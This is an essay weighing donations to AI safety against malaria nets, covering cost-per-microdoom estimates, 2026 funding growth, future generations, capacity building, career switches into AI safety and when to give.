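The estimates published in 2026 all favour AI safety, even without counting future generations. But they deserve less weight than the same number of independent estimates would, because the people who made them mostly belong to the same movement and draw on one another's guesses. Each result also depends on a hunch about how much AI safety work can reduce the risk from AI.

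Most of the figures also concern existential risk, which includes outcomes other than extinction, such as permanent dictatorship. In a *Discussion Thread* for a debate week on extinction, a participant named Owen thought most of the existential risk from AI wouldn't involve human extinction, though a noticeable fraction would. If a quarter of AI catastrophes killed everyone and the rest killed nobody, removing a microdoom of existential risk would prevent only 2,000 deaths. Impact List's price would then be $4.8 million per microdoom of extinction, still well below the break-even price.

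The donor should look for the cheapest microdoom available rather than settle for any AI safety project that is more cost-effective than nets. NunoSempere compares settling to paying $6,000 for headphones because they are worth that much to you, when an excellent pair costs under $500. He would reject any project that costs more than about $30 million per microdoom, a limit he gets by imagining a worldwide effort by 10 to 100 million people that removes the risk entirely. That limit is almost the same as the break-even price with nets, so an AI safety project expected to save fewer present lives per dollar than nets is probably a poor one by the field's own standards too.

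*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing existential risk from AI is justified in most scenarios, even without placing any value on future generations. Jones starts from the roughly $10 million that American agencies will spend to prevent one death. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of dying is worth $100,000 per person.

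This supports much larger government budgets for AI safety, but it doesn't help the donor choose. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* objected that the same money would save far more lives in global health. A government that values a life at $10 million could justify a programme that costs about 2,400 times as much per life saved as the nets.

### Whether the money helps at all

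An AI safety organisation can count its papers, its trainees or the laws it influenced, but it may never learn whether any of them made a catastrophe less likely. Public evaluations might help, but few exist. *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* points out that few people are good at this kind of analysis, that criticising colleagues in a small field takes a thick skin, and that large funders gain little by publishing their reasoning. NunoSempere adds that the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many AI safety grants, spends only about an hour on each.

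Weak feedback is a good reason to distrust high estimates of cost-effectiveness, though it doesn't show that the work fails. One commenter on *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* noted that cost-effectiveness is already hard to estimate in global health, and was more sceptical of estimates for AI safety the higher they were. Impact List's price is about 27 times better than break-even, so a donor who thinks such estimates are typically ten times too optimistic should still prefer AI safety, but should buy nets if they think the factor is a hundred.

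A fellowship could get better evidence by comparing the later careers of applicants it barely accepted with those of applicants it barely rejected. That would show whether the programme produces researchers, but not whether their research makes AI safer.

AI safety work can also make things worse. Michael Dickens, commenting on Hazem's post, believes much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to turn into products, which sped up its development. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, wrote there that even useless work does damage by distracting people, and that exaggerating results feeds false hope. NunoSempere mentions that people from the same circles as AI safety researchers helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose success attracted imitators with fewer scruples.

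The possibility of harm lowers a grant's expected value, but cancels it only if harm is about as likely as benefit, or much larger. The default settings in Rethink Priorities' model give a small AI safety project a 96.4% chance of having no effect, and any effect a 70% chance of being good. If the good and bad effects are equally large, the project is worth 40% of what it would be if every effect were good. That would raise Impact List's price from $1.2 million to $3 million per microdoom.

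An average like this does not justify funding projects at random. Dickens advises people not to start a career in AI safety until they can explain how earlier work did harm and how they will avoid repeating it. Donors can ask organisations the same questions. Testing whether a company's safeguards hold, for example, seems less likely to speed up AI than research that makes models more useful to customers, although it can still reassure a company into releasing a model sooner.

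### A one-in-120-million chance

At $1.2 million per microdoom, the donor's $10,000 reduces the risk of extinction by about one in 120 million. The expected benefit is 67 lives, but the donation will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives. Some people think such tiny probabilities should not guide a decision.

The probability is tiny largely because the donation is small. At the same rate, $1.7 billion would reduce the risk by about 0.14%, or one in 700, and few people would call a government irrational for paying attention to that. If the whole effort is worthwhile, it would be odd if none of the contributions to it were. Suspicion of tiny probabilities makes more sense when the stakes grow as fast as the probability shrinks, because then no doubt about the probability could change the answer. This doesn't happen when the donor counts only the eight billion people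 alive today. A project that reduces the risk by one in a trillion for $10,000 saves 0.008 present lives in expectation, far fewer than the same money spent on nets would save.

Other donors understand the probabilities but dislike the thought of achieving nothing. The chance of preventing no deaths is about 9% with nets and over 99.9999% with an AI safety grant. It is reasonable to care about this in one's own life, but it concerns the donor's part in the outcome, and the children and everyone else at risk care only about whether they live. A donor could be just as cautious on their behalf by worrying most about the worst outcomes, which favours preventing extinction.

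Splitting the money between the two causes would guarantee neither result, but the donor would probably help somebody. It would also save fewer lives in expectation than giving everything to the better option, whichever that is.

### Counting future generations

On the 2026 estimates, AI safety is more cost-effective than nets even counting only people alive today. A donor who finds those estimates too optimistic might still choose AI safety for the sake of future people. Hazem's figure of 90 billion people assumes 3.3 billion births per generation, a 2% chance in each generation that something other than AI ends humanity, and a 50% chance that an AI catastrophe would be permanent. Counting all 90 billion raises the break-even price from $33 million to about $370 million per microdoom. At Lewis's average cost, AI safety would still be less cost-effective than nets unless extinction prevented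 about 700 billion lives.

Other assumptions make the nets look negligible. In Impact List's assumptions for people who focus on the far future, the population reaches 8.3 quadrillion after 711 million years. If even one generation of that size depends on avoiding extinction now, AI safety saves lives for a small fraction of a cent each.

Grilo (2024), in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, sets out the most extreme version of the calculation in order to reject it. He combines a typical funding threshold from other people's estimates, equivalent to $4.6 million per microdoom, with an expected future of 1.4 × 10⁵² lives to get 3 × 10³⁹ lives per dollar.

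Grilo objects to the multiplication because it relies on the assumption that avoiding extinction makes the future as good as the average of all possible futures, an average dominated by a very few extremely good ones. Preventing extinction this decade makes worthless futures less likely, but he expects the probability to move mostly to futures that are only slightly better, such as one in which humanity dies out a little later. He compares this to a pen missing from a desk, which is probably somewhere in the house rather than equally likely to be anywhere light could have reached in the meantime.

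To illustrate, Grilo supposes that the effect on a future worth *v* lives is proportional to *v* × *e*⁻ᵛ, which is practically zero when *v* is 10⁵², but also when *v* is 1,000. Taken literally, the formula implies that preventing extinction wouldn't save even the people alive now, so the decay it assumes is far too fast. With a slower decay, the result depends on the rate chosen.

The replies focused on whether surviving now would lead to long-term survival. The commenter finm imagined a healthy 22-year-old stranded on an island, whose only way home is a dangerous week on a raft. Surviving the week would probably mean living for decades, so making the raft safer adds far more than a week to the person's life expectancy. Owen Cotton-Barratt made a similar point, that averting a death matters a great deal unless it only postpones the death by moments. He also disliked calling extinction work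 "astronomically" cost-effective, because by the same reasoning many ordinary actions would probably have astronomical effects too.

Grilo replied that he knew of no intervention whose measured benefits last more than a few centuries. That is a reason to start out sceptical, but few people have been able to measure anything for that long, and extinction is unusual because it can't be reversed.

The disagreement is about how dangerous the world will be after it survives the arrival of advanced AI. If the chance of extinction is then 1% a year, humanity lasts another 100 years on average, and about 13 billion more people are born at today's rate. Counting them multiplies the value of a microdoom by less than three. If the chance is 0.01% a year, humanity lasts 10,000 years on average, and the multiplier is over 160. Someone should therefore count many future people if they think the next decade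 is exceptionally dangerous and later centuries will be safe, but few if they expect one danger after another.

Alexandrie and Eden give another reason for caution in *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?* They accept that all future welfare counts equally, but question the assumptions that humanity would fully recover from any disaster short of extinction and that saving lives is the cheapest way to increase the population in the long run. Permanently expanding natural resources, for example, might do more. If either assumption fails, preventing extinction is no longer uniquely cost-effective, though it could still be better than nets. Several participants in the debate week also expected the future to contain more suffering than happiness, in which case the welfare of future generations would be a reason against preventing extinction.

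None of this affects the break-even calculation for people alive today. If Grilo's argument succeeds, it removes the astronomical multiplier and leaves the donor comparing $33 million with the estimates in the table.

### If misaligned AI kills everyone

Some people argue more simply that if misaligned AI kills everyone, nothing else we do now will have mattered, so preventing that should come first.

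The same argument would apply to any large enough disaster. A full-scale nuclear war would also wipe out most of what charities achieve, yet hardly anyone thinks all other work should stop until that risk is gone. The philosopher Toby Ord once put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in a thousand from nuclear weapons and one in ten from AI. That hundredfold difference is an excellent reason to spend more on AI safety, but his figures still leave a 90% chance that AI causes no such catastrophe, in which case work on malaria or farm animals keeps its value.

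AI differs from nuclear weapons in other ways that might justify more spending. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, while a hostile AI might not. People are also still designing AI systems, so working on AI now may be like working on nuclear weapons in 1943, when a few decisions could have changed a great deal. The first difference concerns how bad the outcome would be and the second how much a donation can affect it, so both belong in an ordinary cost-benefit comparison.

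The case for funding AI safety work depends on the risk being both large and reducible. If AI were going to kill everyone in 2035 whatever anyone did, malaria nets would be a better use of the money, because they could still give some children several more years while safety work would achieve nothing. A donor who puts the risk at 90% but sees no way to lower it has less reason to fund safety work than one who puts it at 5% and knows of a project that could reduce it.

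Predictions that one technology will determine everything have been wrong before. In 1951 Bertrand Russell wrote that, barring something unforeseeable, the century would end with human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government. None of these happened, and people who spent those decades working on vaccines or farming didn't waste their time. Russell's mistake is weak evidence about the danger from AI, but it is a reason not to bet everything on a short list of possible outcomes.

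### The next dollar

Estimates for the whole field describe what the average dollar does, and AI safety has far more funding than it had a year ago. The funding figures come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, updated in November 2026, which warns that many are best guesses and that some money may be counted twice.

| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
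| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Total | $490 million | $1.7 billion |

GiveWell expects to grant about $1 billion this year across all its programmes. So the old argument that hardly anyone funds AI safety no longer holds for philanthropy, although $1.7 billion is still a tiny fraction of what companies spend on building AI.

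Each extra dollar does less as the field's funding grows. We can estimate how much less by assuming that each doubling of spending, kept up for five years, cuts the risk of extinction by a twentieth. This borrows Hazem's assumption about research effort, and nobody has good evidence for it. Hazem cites a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and experts put it at 3%.

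| Chance that AI causes extinction | Next microdoom at 2025 spending | Next microdoom at 2026 spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | $9 million | $31 million |
| 3% | $1.1 million | $3.9 million |
| 10% | $0.3 million | $1.2 million |

One year's growth in funding made an additional dollar for AI safety about 3.5 times less effective. Counting only present lives, someone who agrees with the superforecasters would have found AI safety clearly better than bed nets before that growth and about equal after it. For someone who puts the risk at 10%, AI safety is still far better. If doubling the funding cuts the risk by only a hundredth, AI safety's cost per life saved rises fivefold on all three risk estimates, which makes nets the better choice on the superforecasters' estimate but not on the other two.

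Much more money may be coming. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, and the company plans to put another 5% of its stock into a public benefit fund. Many employees also intend to give, but can't sell or donate most of their shares until next spring. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff would together hold about $370 billion for philanthropy. TNW notes that paying out a tenth of this each year would provide $37 billion.

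Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. Global health and animal welfare charities are seeking money from the same donors, and the sums depend on share prices. If a tenth of the $37 billion went to AI safety, the field's funding would roughly triple again. On the same assumptions, the next microdoom would then cost $3.8 million for someone who puts the risk at 10%, or nearly $100 million on the superforecasters' figure. New money for global health would also make each additional dollar spent on nets less effective. For now, the malaria charity can still use more. *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history* points out that the $276 million covers one country for three years.

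### Where small donations might still matter

Published sources cover how much money AI safety has in much more detail than which work lacks funding. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes a lot of urgent work that nobody is doing yet and says the funder is eager to pay for more of it. If so, the field may lack people and organisations able to do the work at least as much as it lacks money.

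Well-known technical groups seem the least likely to need a small donor. FAR.AI, which researches the safety of advanced models, secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025 from Coefficient Giving and others, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). A gift of $10,000 would add about 0.03% to that, and might only lead a large funder to give slightly less next time.

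Money is more likely to make a difference at small and new projects. Coefficient Giving's 226 AI safety grants in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million. Per grantmaking employee, it expects to give away about $14 million this year and Longview expects to give away $27 million, so their staff have little time for $10,000 requests. Some of the smaller funders that might have handled such requests are struggling. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists one that received $10 million in 2023 and now seems to be spending the last of its money, and another that was still looking for new leaders in April 2026.

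A donor could also fund work that might embarrass AI companies. TNW observes that as AI safety funding comes to depend on the value of AI companies, so does independent scrutiny of them. A group that investigates Anthropic, for example, might reasonably refuse money from Anthropic's founders or staff, or fail to get it. A donor with no stake in the industry can fund such a group without that conflict of interest, and $10,000 may be a noticeable part of its budget.

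A small project may be a poor one, and large funders may have turned it down for good reasons. The donor should ask which funders it has applied to, what they said, and what it would do with $10,000 that it otherwise couldn't. A donor who lacks the time or knowledge to judge the answers could give through a specialist fund, but their money would then pay for something close to that fund's weakest grant. At the break-even price of $33 million, that grant needs to reduce the risk of extinction by only 3 in ten billion per $10,000, though it could increase the risk instead.

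## Capacity and skills that last

The comparison between nets and AI safety has so far counted only what each gift achieves directly. People who run charities often reply that this leaves out much of what they do. A malaria campaign also trains health workers, gives an organisation practice for the next campaign and earns its staff the trust of a health ministry. Researchers who study the campaign learn what works, and governments and the public are more likely to listen to a charity with a good record. Capacity building is spending now on staff, organisations, skills and relationships that will do good later, and a donor could count that later good as a second return on the same money.

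Fast change might even increase this return. If AI designs a malaria drug in 2028, someone will still have to get it to villages, and recruiting health workers and earning wary families' trust takes more than a month. Rethink Priorities warned that a cause that pauses work until AI's effects are clear will lose expertise and resources, and may have nobody left to respond.

The donor's $10,000 would add little lasting capacity, though, because it mostly buys nets, and the Against Malaria Foundation would keep its staff and contacts without it. With a generous 50% bonus for capacity, the 2.4 deaths prevented would count as 3.6. Impact List's estimate of the cost of saving a life through AI safety implies 67 lives for the same money, so a donor who accepts it would still choose AI safety. The bonus could change the choice only for a donor who thinks the two are nearly equal, and that donor would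 have to add a bonus for AI safety too, since its grants also train people and build organisations.

### Why short timelines hurt capacity building

Capacity-building takes years to produce results. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, estimates the delay for university groups. A typical member is 20 and needs about three years to start contributing much to AI safety, so someone who joined in 2025 would reach that point in 2028. That leaves a few years of useful work on MacAskill's median timeline, but almost none on shorter timelines, where extra safety researchers would matter most.

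If a recruit needs three years of preparation and would then do ten equally useful years of work, a 5% annual chance of obsolescence leaves roughly 69% of that work's value. A 15% chance leaves roughly 33%, and a 40% chance roughly 5%.

Supporters of capacity building answer that its benefits compound, because trained people train others. This can make up for the delay if growth is fast enough. When the annual chance is *h*, each year of delay has to multiply the eventual work by at least 1 ÷ (1 − *h*), which means growth of at least 5%, 18% or 67% a year at the three rates. Small teams have grown faster than that for a while. Weronika Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and that Coefficient Giving tripled its technical safety team. Zurek suspects that even faster growth would have lowered the quality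 of their work, and a whole field can't triple every year for long.

Different kinds of capacity also lose their value at different times. A safety researcher's training stops being useful once AI systems do the research better, or after a catastrophe. A health worker's training stays useful until villages no longer need people to bring them medicine, which could be years later, so its estimated annual chance of becoming useless should be lower.

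### Three questions

Before paying extra for capacity, a donor can ask whether it will be ready before AI changes the world, whether it will still be useful during or after the change, and whether investing directly in the needed capacity would be cheaper. The donor can multiply the probabilities for the first two questions. If AI has a 15% chance of changing the world each year, a team that takes three years to build has a 61% chance of being ready in time. If it then has a one-in-three chance of staying useful after the change, the donor should count only about a fifth of what it might do in the changed world.

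The third question helps people avoid a common mistake. A health charity may well produce a few people who later become good at AI policy, but someone who wants more AI policy experts should compare the cost of getting them this way with the cost of training them directly.

**A vaccine delivery network** consists of the health workers, refrigerators, vehicles and records that get vaccines to children. It does well on readiness because much of it already exists and a newly trained vaccinator can start within months. It would probably stay useful too, since faster drug discovery means more new products to deliver. Some of the equipment might not, for example if the new malaria drug turned out to be a pill that needs no refrigeration. Funding the network directly prepares for AI-designed medicines and saves children in the meantime, but it is a very expensive way to prevent an AI catastrophe.

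The network's weakness is that it needs new funding every year, as became clear when the United States cut its aid in 2025. A clinic that opens in 2027 will help deliver a drug in 2031 only if someone funds it in between.

**A corporate campaign team** persuades companies to treat animals better, usually by threatening to embarrass those that refuse. These teams have a good record. In *Tyler Johnston on helping farmed animals*, Johnston, then at the animal charity The Humane League, said the share of hens kept cage-free had risen from 5% to 36% since 2015, and that people credit the campaigns. But *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* says many campaigns take three to five years to make a difference. An experienced team is ready now, but a donor who starts a new one can expect little before 2030.

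Such a team could stay useful by moving to new targets. It might oppose bans on cultivated meat or put pressure on AI companies, as Johnston went on to do when he founded The Midas Project, a watchdog that uses tactics from animal advocacy. The group started with less than $25,000 and some volunteers, according to Manifund's *The Midas Project*. Its first campaign asked Cognition, a small AI coding company, to test its system for dangerous capabilities. Cognition responded by publishing an acceptable use policy, but Johnston didn't think the campaign had been strong enough yet. He explained that he had chosen a small company because the group needed to build up supporters and a reputation before taking on the largest ones. He discusses the group's later investigation of OpenAI, and the subpoena OpenAI sent it, in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics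 (with Tyler Johnston)*.

So the campaigning skills carried over, but the supporters and the reputation did not. On the third question, if $25,000 can start a campaign against AI companies, a donor who wants such campaigns should fund one, and should support an animal charity for what it does for animals.

**An AI policy fellowship** trains people for government and think-tank jobs. It lasts months, so graduates can start work before the dates most forecasts give for transformative AI. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from a career-advice nonprofit, offers some evidence that graduates use the training. When governments set up institutes to study AI risks, many of the people they hired had gained their experience in fellowships or research programmes funded by philanthropists. It is harder to say whether the skills will stay useful after transformative AI arrives, because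 the most important laws may already be in place by then, or nobody may be enforcing any laws.

Capacity building is already a form of direct investment, and Coefficient Giving funds a lot of it. Its *Navigating Transformative AI* lists capacity building among the things it funds, alongside new projects that would matter most if timelines are short. It is less clear how much another fellowship would add. Zurek counted roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for policy work and guessed that several hundred fellows finish each year. At least a few of these programs accepted fewer people than they had room for, which may mean they couldn't find enough good applicants. About 80% of fellows seem to stay in the field, though Zurek treats that figure with caution. If half of those who stay would have entered the field anyway, 100 places add 40 people. Employers also want experienced political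 operators, and no fellowship can produce them in six months.

### Which skills carry over

A worker who leaves a health or animal charity takes some of its capacity with them. Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) analyses what employers wanted in AI safety jobs advertised on 80,000 Hours' job board between March 2023 and March 2026. Research was the most common requirement, at 43%. The table gives the nearest match for five skills people learn in charities.

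| Skill | Demand in AI safety | What a newcomer usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Operations and management | Operations in 15% to 19% of postings, management in 14% | Little for finance or law, a lot of context for running programmes |
| Regulatory advocacy | Policy in 24% | Technical knowledge, contacts in the right agencies |
| Campaigning | Outreach in 7%, but 21% at nonprofits | Supporters who care about AI |
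| Grantmaking | Only 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide, and funders want more | Judgement about AI projects and the people behind them |
| Trial design | No category of its own, data skills in 2% | Knowledge of machine learning |

Operations and management skills carry over best, and they have the most documented career moves. 80,000 Hours' *How three mid-career professionals found work in AI safety* describes Nathan, who managed $20 billion of investment funds and now runs finance at Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work inside. It also describes Cameron, who managed data products for banks for ten years, then became a research manager at MATS, a large AI safety fellowship, and later at the UK's AI Security Institute. Cameron found experience managing people and projects useful, but not technical experience. *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* (2025) is a first-person account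 of a late-career switch to operations director at MATS. None of the three came from a malaria charity, but the work is similar. Leadership jobs also suit people with these skills, since only 9% of the leadership postings called for research skills.

Communications staff have made the move too. After more than ten years working for the Red Cross and the United Nations, Renn searched for five or six months before finding a job leading communications at SaferAI, an AI policy organisation. Renn's and Johnston's are the closest documented cases to a charity worker moving into AI safety.

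Experience in regulatory advocacy should carry over well to AI policy in the same jurisdiction, but poorly elsewhere. Someone who has spent years getting European Union laws on hen cages passed knows how the EU makes rules, and could use that knowledge to work on AI rules. A person with contacts in the Congolese health ministry can't use them in Washington, and some American government jobs are open only to citizens.

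According to 80,000 Hours, experience making grants in other fields is of some use in AI safety, but a newcomer still needs to understand AI risk well enough to spot a bad proposal. 80,000 Hours also says that skills learned in AI grantmaking may be hard to use outside the field. This matters to anyone who might want to return to their previous field if transformative AI turns out to be far off.

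There are no documented cases of trial designers moving into AI safety work. They could test whether AI safety fellowships work, or measure how much an AI system helps a novice do something dangerous, but few employers advertise for this. A trial designer may do more good by staying in health and preparing trial sites for a surge of AI-designed drugs. Coefficient Giving suggested funding such preparation in its call for proposals.

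Looking only at people who succeeded makes entering AI safety seem easier than it is. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field. Thirteen of them, with 15 years' experience on average, called it the most complicated career change they had made. One organisation received 670 applications for a single job. One candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a role managing a small team. A commenter with more than 20 years in public health had heard from several people that former government employees were too rigid for AI work, although public health workers constantly have to act on poor information.

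Some of these employers are probably turning good people away. But one found that candidates with impressive operations résumés did surprisingly badly in trial work, so a long career elsewhere doesn't guarantee that skills will transfer.

### Learning first or moving now

A worker who expects to end up in AI safety could move now, or first spend two years learning to run projects at a charity. Suppose a career lasts 40 years, and there is a constant annual chance that AI makes human safety work useless. To make up for the delay, the charity job has to make the worker more productive in every later year than moving now would have. They would need to be 13% more productive if the annual chance is 5%, 38% if it is 15%, and 178% if it is 40%. Two years of real responsibility might give someone a 13% or even a 38% advantage, but hardly any job could give them 178%, especially since the person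 who moves now will be learning too.

This leaves out the good that the charity work does in the meantime and assumes that an AI safety organisation will hire the worker today, but many won't. Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships in 2026, and many of those programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The field lacks senior people who can supervise these fellows. BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that employers want people with a strong track record who can lead work without much help. For a 23-year-old with no offers, managing a team at a malaria charity could lead to an AI safety job faster than a year of applications.

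People with ten years of experience have less reason to wait. Cameron decided to switch in August 2023 and applied for about 20 jobs, but did not start until January 2025, partly because they had a new baby and wanted a permanent job in London. Cameron and Nathan both wish they had moved sooner, though people whose move worked out are more likely to feel that way than those who gave up. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* describes talented professionals who spent months trying to enter the field and then left for other sectors.

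People can test a move into AI safety without quitting their jobs. BlueDot's courses came first among the recommended ways to prepare in 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), which drew on 38 leaders of AI safety organisations. Renn, who now sees applications from the employer's side, says side projects can save a candidate who would otherwise be rejected. Coefficient Giving funds some people while they change careers, which makes leaving a salary less risky. Someone with a good charity job can apply for AI safety jobs while still in it and leave once they have an offer.

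### Planning for AI without leaving

Conrad's August 2026 post was for grantmakers who intend to stay where they are. He compared them to global health and climate funders, most of whom failed to plan in 2023 and 2024 for a roughly 50% chance that Donald Trump would win the presidency, and were unprepared for the resulting cuts. To avoid the same mistake with AI, he wanted grantmakers to fund more work that would still be useful if transformative AI came soon, and to look for unusual projects that might do 10 to 100 times as much good as their normal grants in that case. He also told them to read about AI, use it for far more research on each grant, and get to know people in AI safety, so that they would have less to learn if a crisis required everyone to switch.

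He wrote the post quickly and was about 70% confident in some version of it. Most of the advice takes little effort to follow and would be worth following even at the 5% annual chance.

The commenter Dicentra found it strange that someone could move so far towards short AI timelines without reconsidering whether to work in another field. Conrad agreed and said he had been thinking about this for months, but he doubted that many grantmakers in global health or animal welfare would switch. He thought they had a comparative advantage in their current fields, so they would give up more by leaving than others would, and an AI funder could do better by hiring someone with years of experience at an AI nonprofit. He also mentioned personal identity and organisational reasons, and admitted that all of this might be a form of denial.

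His answer about comparative advantage is weaker than it sounds, because the better candidate may not be available. Experienced people in AI safety are scarce, and moving one into grantmaking takes them away from other important work. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, says that when it hires one fewer grantmaker, the tens of millions of dollars that person would have granted usually go unspent for another year. If the annual chance of obsolescence is 15%, spending the money now is better than waiting if the newcomer's grants are at least 85% as good as those a specialist would make a year later. If the chance is 40%, they need to be only 60% as good. Muehlhauser's claim deserves some skepticism, because he is recruiting and Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, which published his remark. A newcomer's grants could also easily fall below these thresholds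 or do harm.

Even if Conrad would make a poor AI grantmaker, he might be good at another job in the field. Comparative advantage is a reason to compare particular jobs, including ones with different titles, but it can't show that everyone in a profession should stay in their current jobs.

Nearly everyone in this debate can be suspected of denial. People who have given ten years to a cause have friends, status and a salary in it, and can always find an argument for carrying on. Small changes, such as adding a paragraph on AI to next year's strategy, are especially tempting because they feel like a response. A useful check is to imagine being offered one's present job today, as an outsider with the same skills and the same beliefs about AI. Someone who would turn it down needs a better reason to stay than having started. It also helps to write down in advance what evidence would justify leaving,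 because evidence is easy to explain away once it arrives.

Self-interest can also push people toward AI safety. MacAskill estimates that some employers pay new technical safety researchers around $1 million a year, including shares, for exciting, high-status work. A person who leaves animal welfare for such a job should be at least as suspicious of their own reasoning as one who stays.

### MacAskill's third way

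MacAskill sees the same habit in effective altruism as a whole. He defines AGI strictly, as AI that can do almost any mental task as well as an expert and more cheaply. As AGI approaches, some people expect the movement to fade and AI safety to take its place, while others want it to return to global health, animal welfare and effective giving. MacAskill proposes a third option, in which the movement makes the transition to a world with AGI a central mission and treats it as much more than an AI safety problem.

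He would keep global health, factory farming, AI safety and pandemic prevention, and add causes that few people work on. These include the welfare and rights of AI systems, the character that companies give them, mass persuasion by AI, coups that AI makes possible, and how space is governed. He suggests that about 15% of people in the movement should work mainly on the new causes for now, rising to 30% or more, and that at least half should consider moving to them within a few years. He thinks an extra person working on these causes usually does more good than an extra person in technical safety, which already attracts recruits with fellowships and high salaries.

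However, the new causes have hardly any organisations to join. MacAskill expects most interested people to follow other careers for now and switch once there are more places to work, much as people interested in AI takeover did around 2014. This favours building general skills such as management and clear writing. He accepts that the argument works less well if timelines are very short, because the organisations may not exist in time. He answers that the work still does some good in those cases, and that longer timelines deserve attention too.

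Nick Laing, a commenter, worried that this undervalued people who are already getting things done. He argued that most of the world's biggest charities are over 50 years old, and that workers who keep moving to the newest cause lose influence that took years to earn. MacAskill replied that the best causes are very unlikely to stay the same through such rapid change, and that social movements often stick to old priorities, as environmentalists did in opposing nuclear power. Both points can hold for different people. A country director whom a health ministry trusts has a lot to lose by leaving, while a 25-year-old fundraiser would lose little by switching causes.

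### Old causes that might help with AI

Another reason to stay, according to Rethink Priorities, is that work on animals, pandemics or institutions might make the arrival of advanced AI go better. If AI systems learn their values from what people write and do, persuading people to care about animals could lead to AI that treats animals better. Systems for detecting new diseases, and the international agreements that support them, would help against a pathogen designed with AI and might give governments practice at cooperating in an AI emergency. Open and competent governments would be better at sharing AI's benefits and harder for a small group to capture.

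Of these links, the one for pandemics is the most convincing, because AI directly increases the danger and the same defences work whether or not AI designed the pathogen. The one for animals is weaker. Vaintrob and West doubted that changes to today's models would carry over to much more powerful ones, and feared that clumsily specified values could backfire, for instance if an AI preserved farms in a kinder form when they would otherwise have disappeared. The link for institutions is plausible, but few countries become well governed within five years.

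It would also be a remarkable coincidence if the work someone was already doing were the best way to prepare for AI. Rethink Priorities claims only that such work contributes, not that it is the most effective way to help. A pandemic researcher can reasonably count a large benefit for AI preparedness on top of the work's ordinary benefit. The donor's nets might make the Congo slightly healthier and more stable, but their effect on how AI turns out is too small and uncertain to count alongside the 2.4 deaths they prevent.

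## Whether to give now, save or split

A donor who has chosen a cause still has to decide when to give. *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (ScienceMon, 2025) makes the simplest case for giving to global health quickly. If superintelligence comes soon and goes horribly, ScienceMon won't be around to help anyone in 2040, and if it goes wonderfully, nobody will need the help very much, so in either case the money does more good now.

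That is a good argument about when to give, but it doesn't help a donor choose between causes. It compares nets today with nets in 2040, and a similar comparison would favour AI safety work today over AI safety work in 2040. ScienceMon, a biologist, set AI safety aside for lack of technical skills and firm policy views, but a donor only has to find someone who has them. Jackson Wagner, a commenter, had earlier written that it "almost seems like parody" for a funder to expect world-changing AI and respond by rushing out short-term relief instead of trying to influence the change. Wagner later explained that the criticism was meant for very large funders, and that anyone giving to effective health charities was doing something admirable.

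The argument also leaves out every future between the two extremes. Another commenter, Caleb Maresca, feared that AI might replace most human labour, so that people's wealth would depend mainly on what they already owned. Billions of people could then have no work or savings, while anyone with investments grew richer. Farm animals might still need help. In Latham-Proença's central scenario, which is somewhat similar, rich economies take off while poor countries gain nothing extra for ten years. Tristan Cook, whose model of fast and slow spending covers a related question, replied that he still favoured giving more aggressively. He thought AI would most likely disempower or kill humanity, and that most good outcomes would be too strange for money to matter much.

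The middle future can matter to a donor even if it is unlikely. Suppose there is a 20% chance that poverty persists in ten years, and an 80% chance that savings are useless by then. If the savings grow by 5% a year, they reach 1.6 times their original value, and saving is worth about a third as much as giving now. If an AI boom multiplies them by ten, saving is worth twice as much as giving now, provided that helping someone still costs the same. ScienceMon's conclusion holds at ordinary rates of return, but may not at the returns some people expect from AI.

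### Why Coefficient Giving sped up

Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) set out the funder's planned giving through GiveWell for 2026, but seven months later the funder raised the sum from $175 million to $1 billion. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) calls this a one-off surge and gives three reasons for spending faster.

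The most important reason to give now is that Coefficient Giving expects much more money for global health in the next few years, both from other donors and from Good Ventures, the foundation of its main backers, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Once that money arrives, more funders will compete for the best opportunities, so a dollar given before then saves more lives. Charities also need time to hire staff and expand into new regions. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has spent months preparing for larger donations. Pollard reports that it secured investment this year for a supply chain that can provide many more phones.

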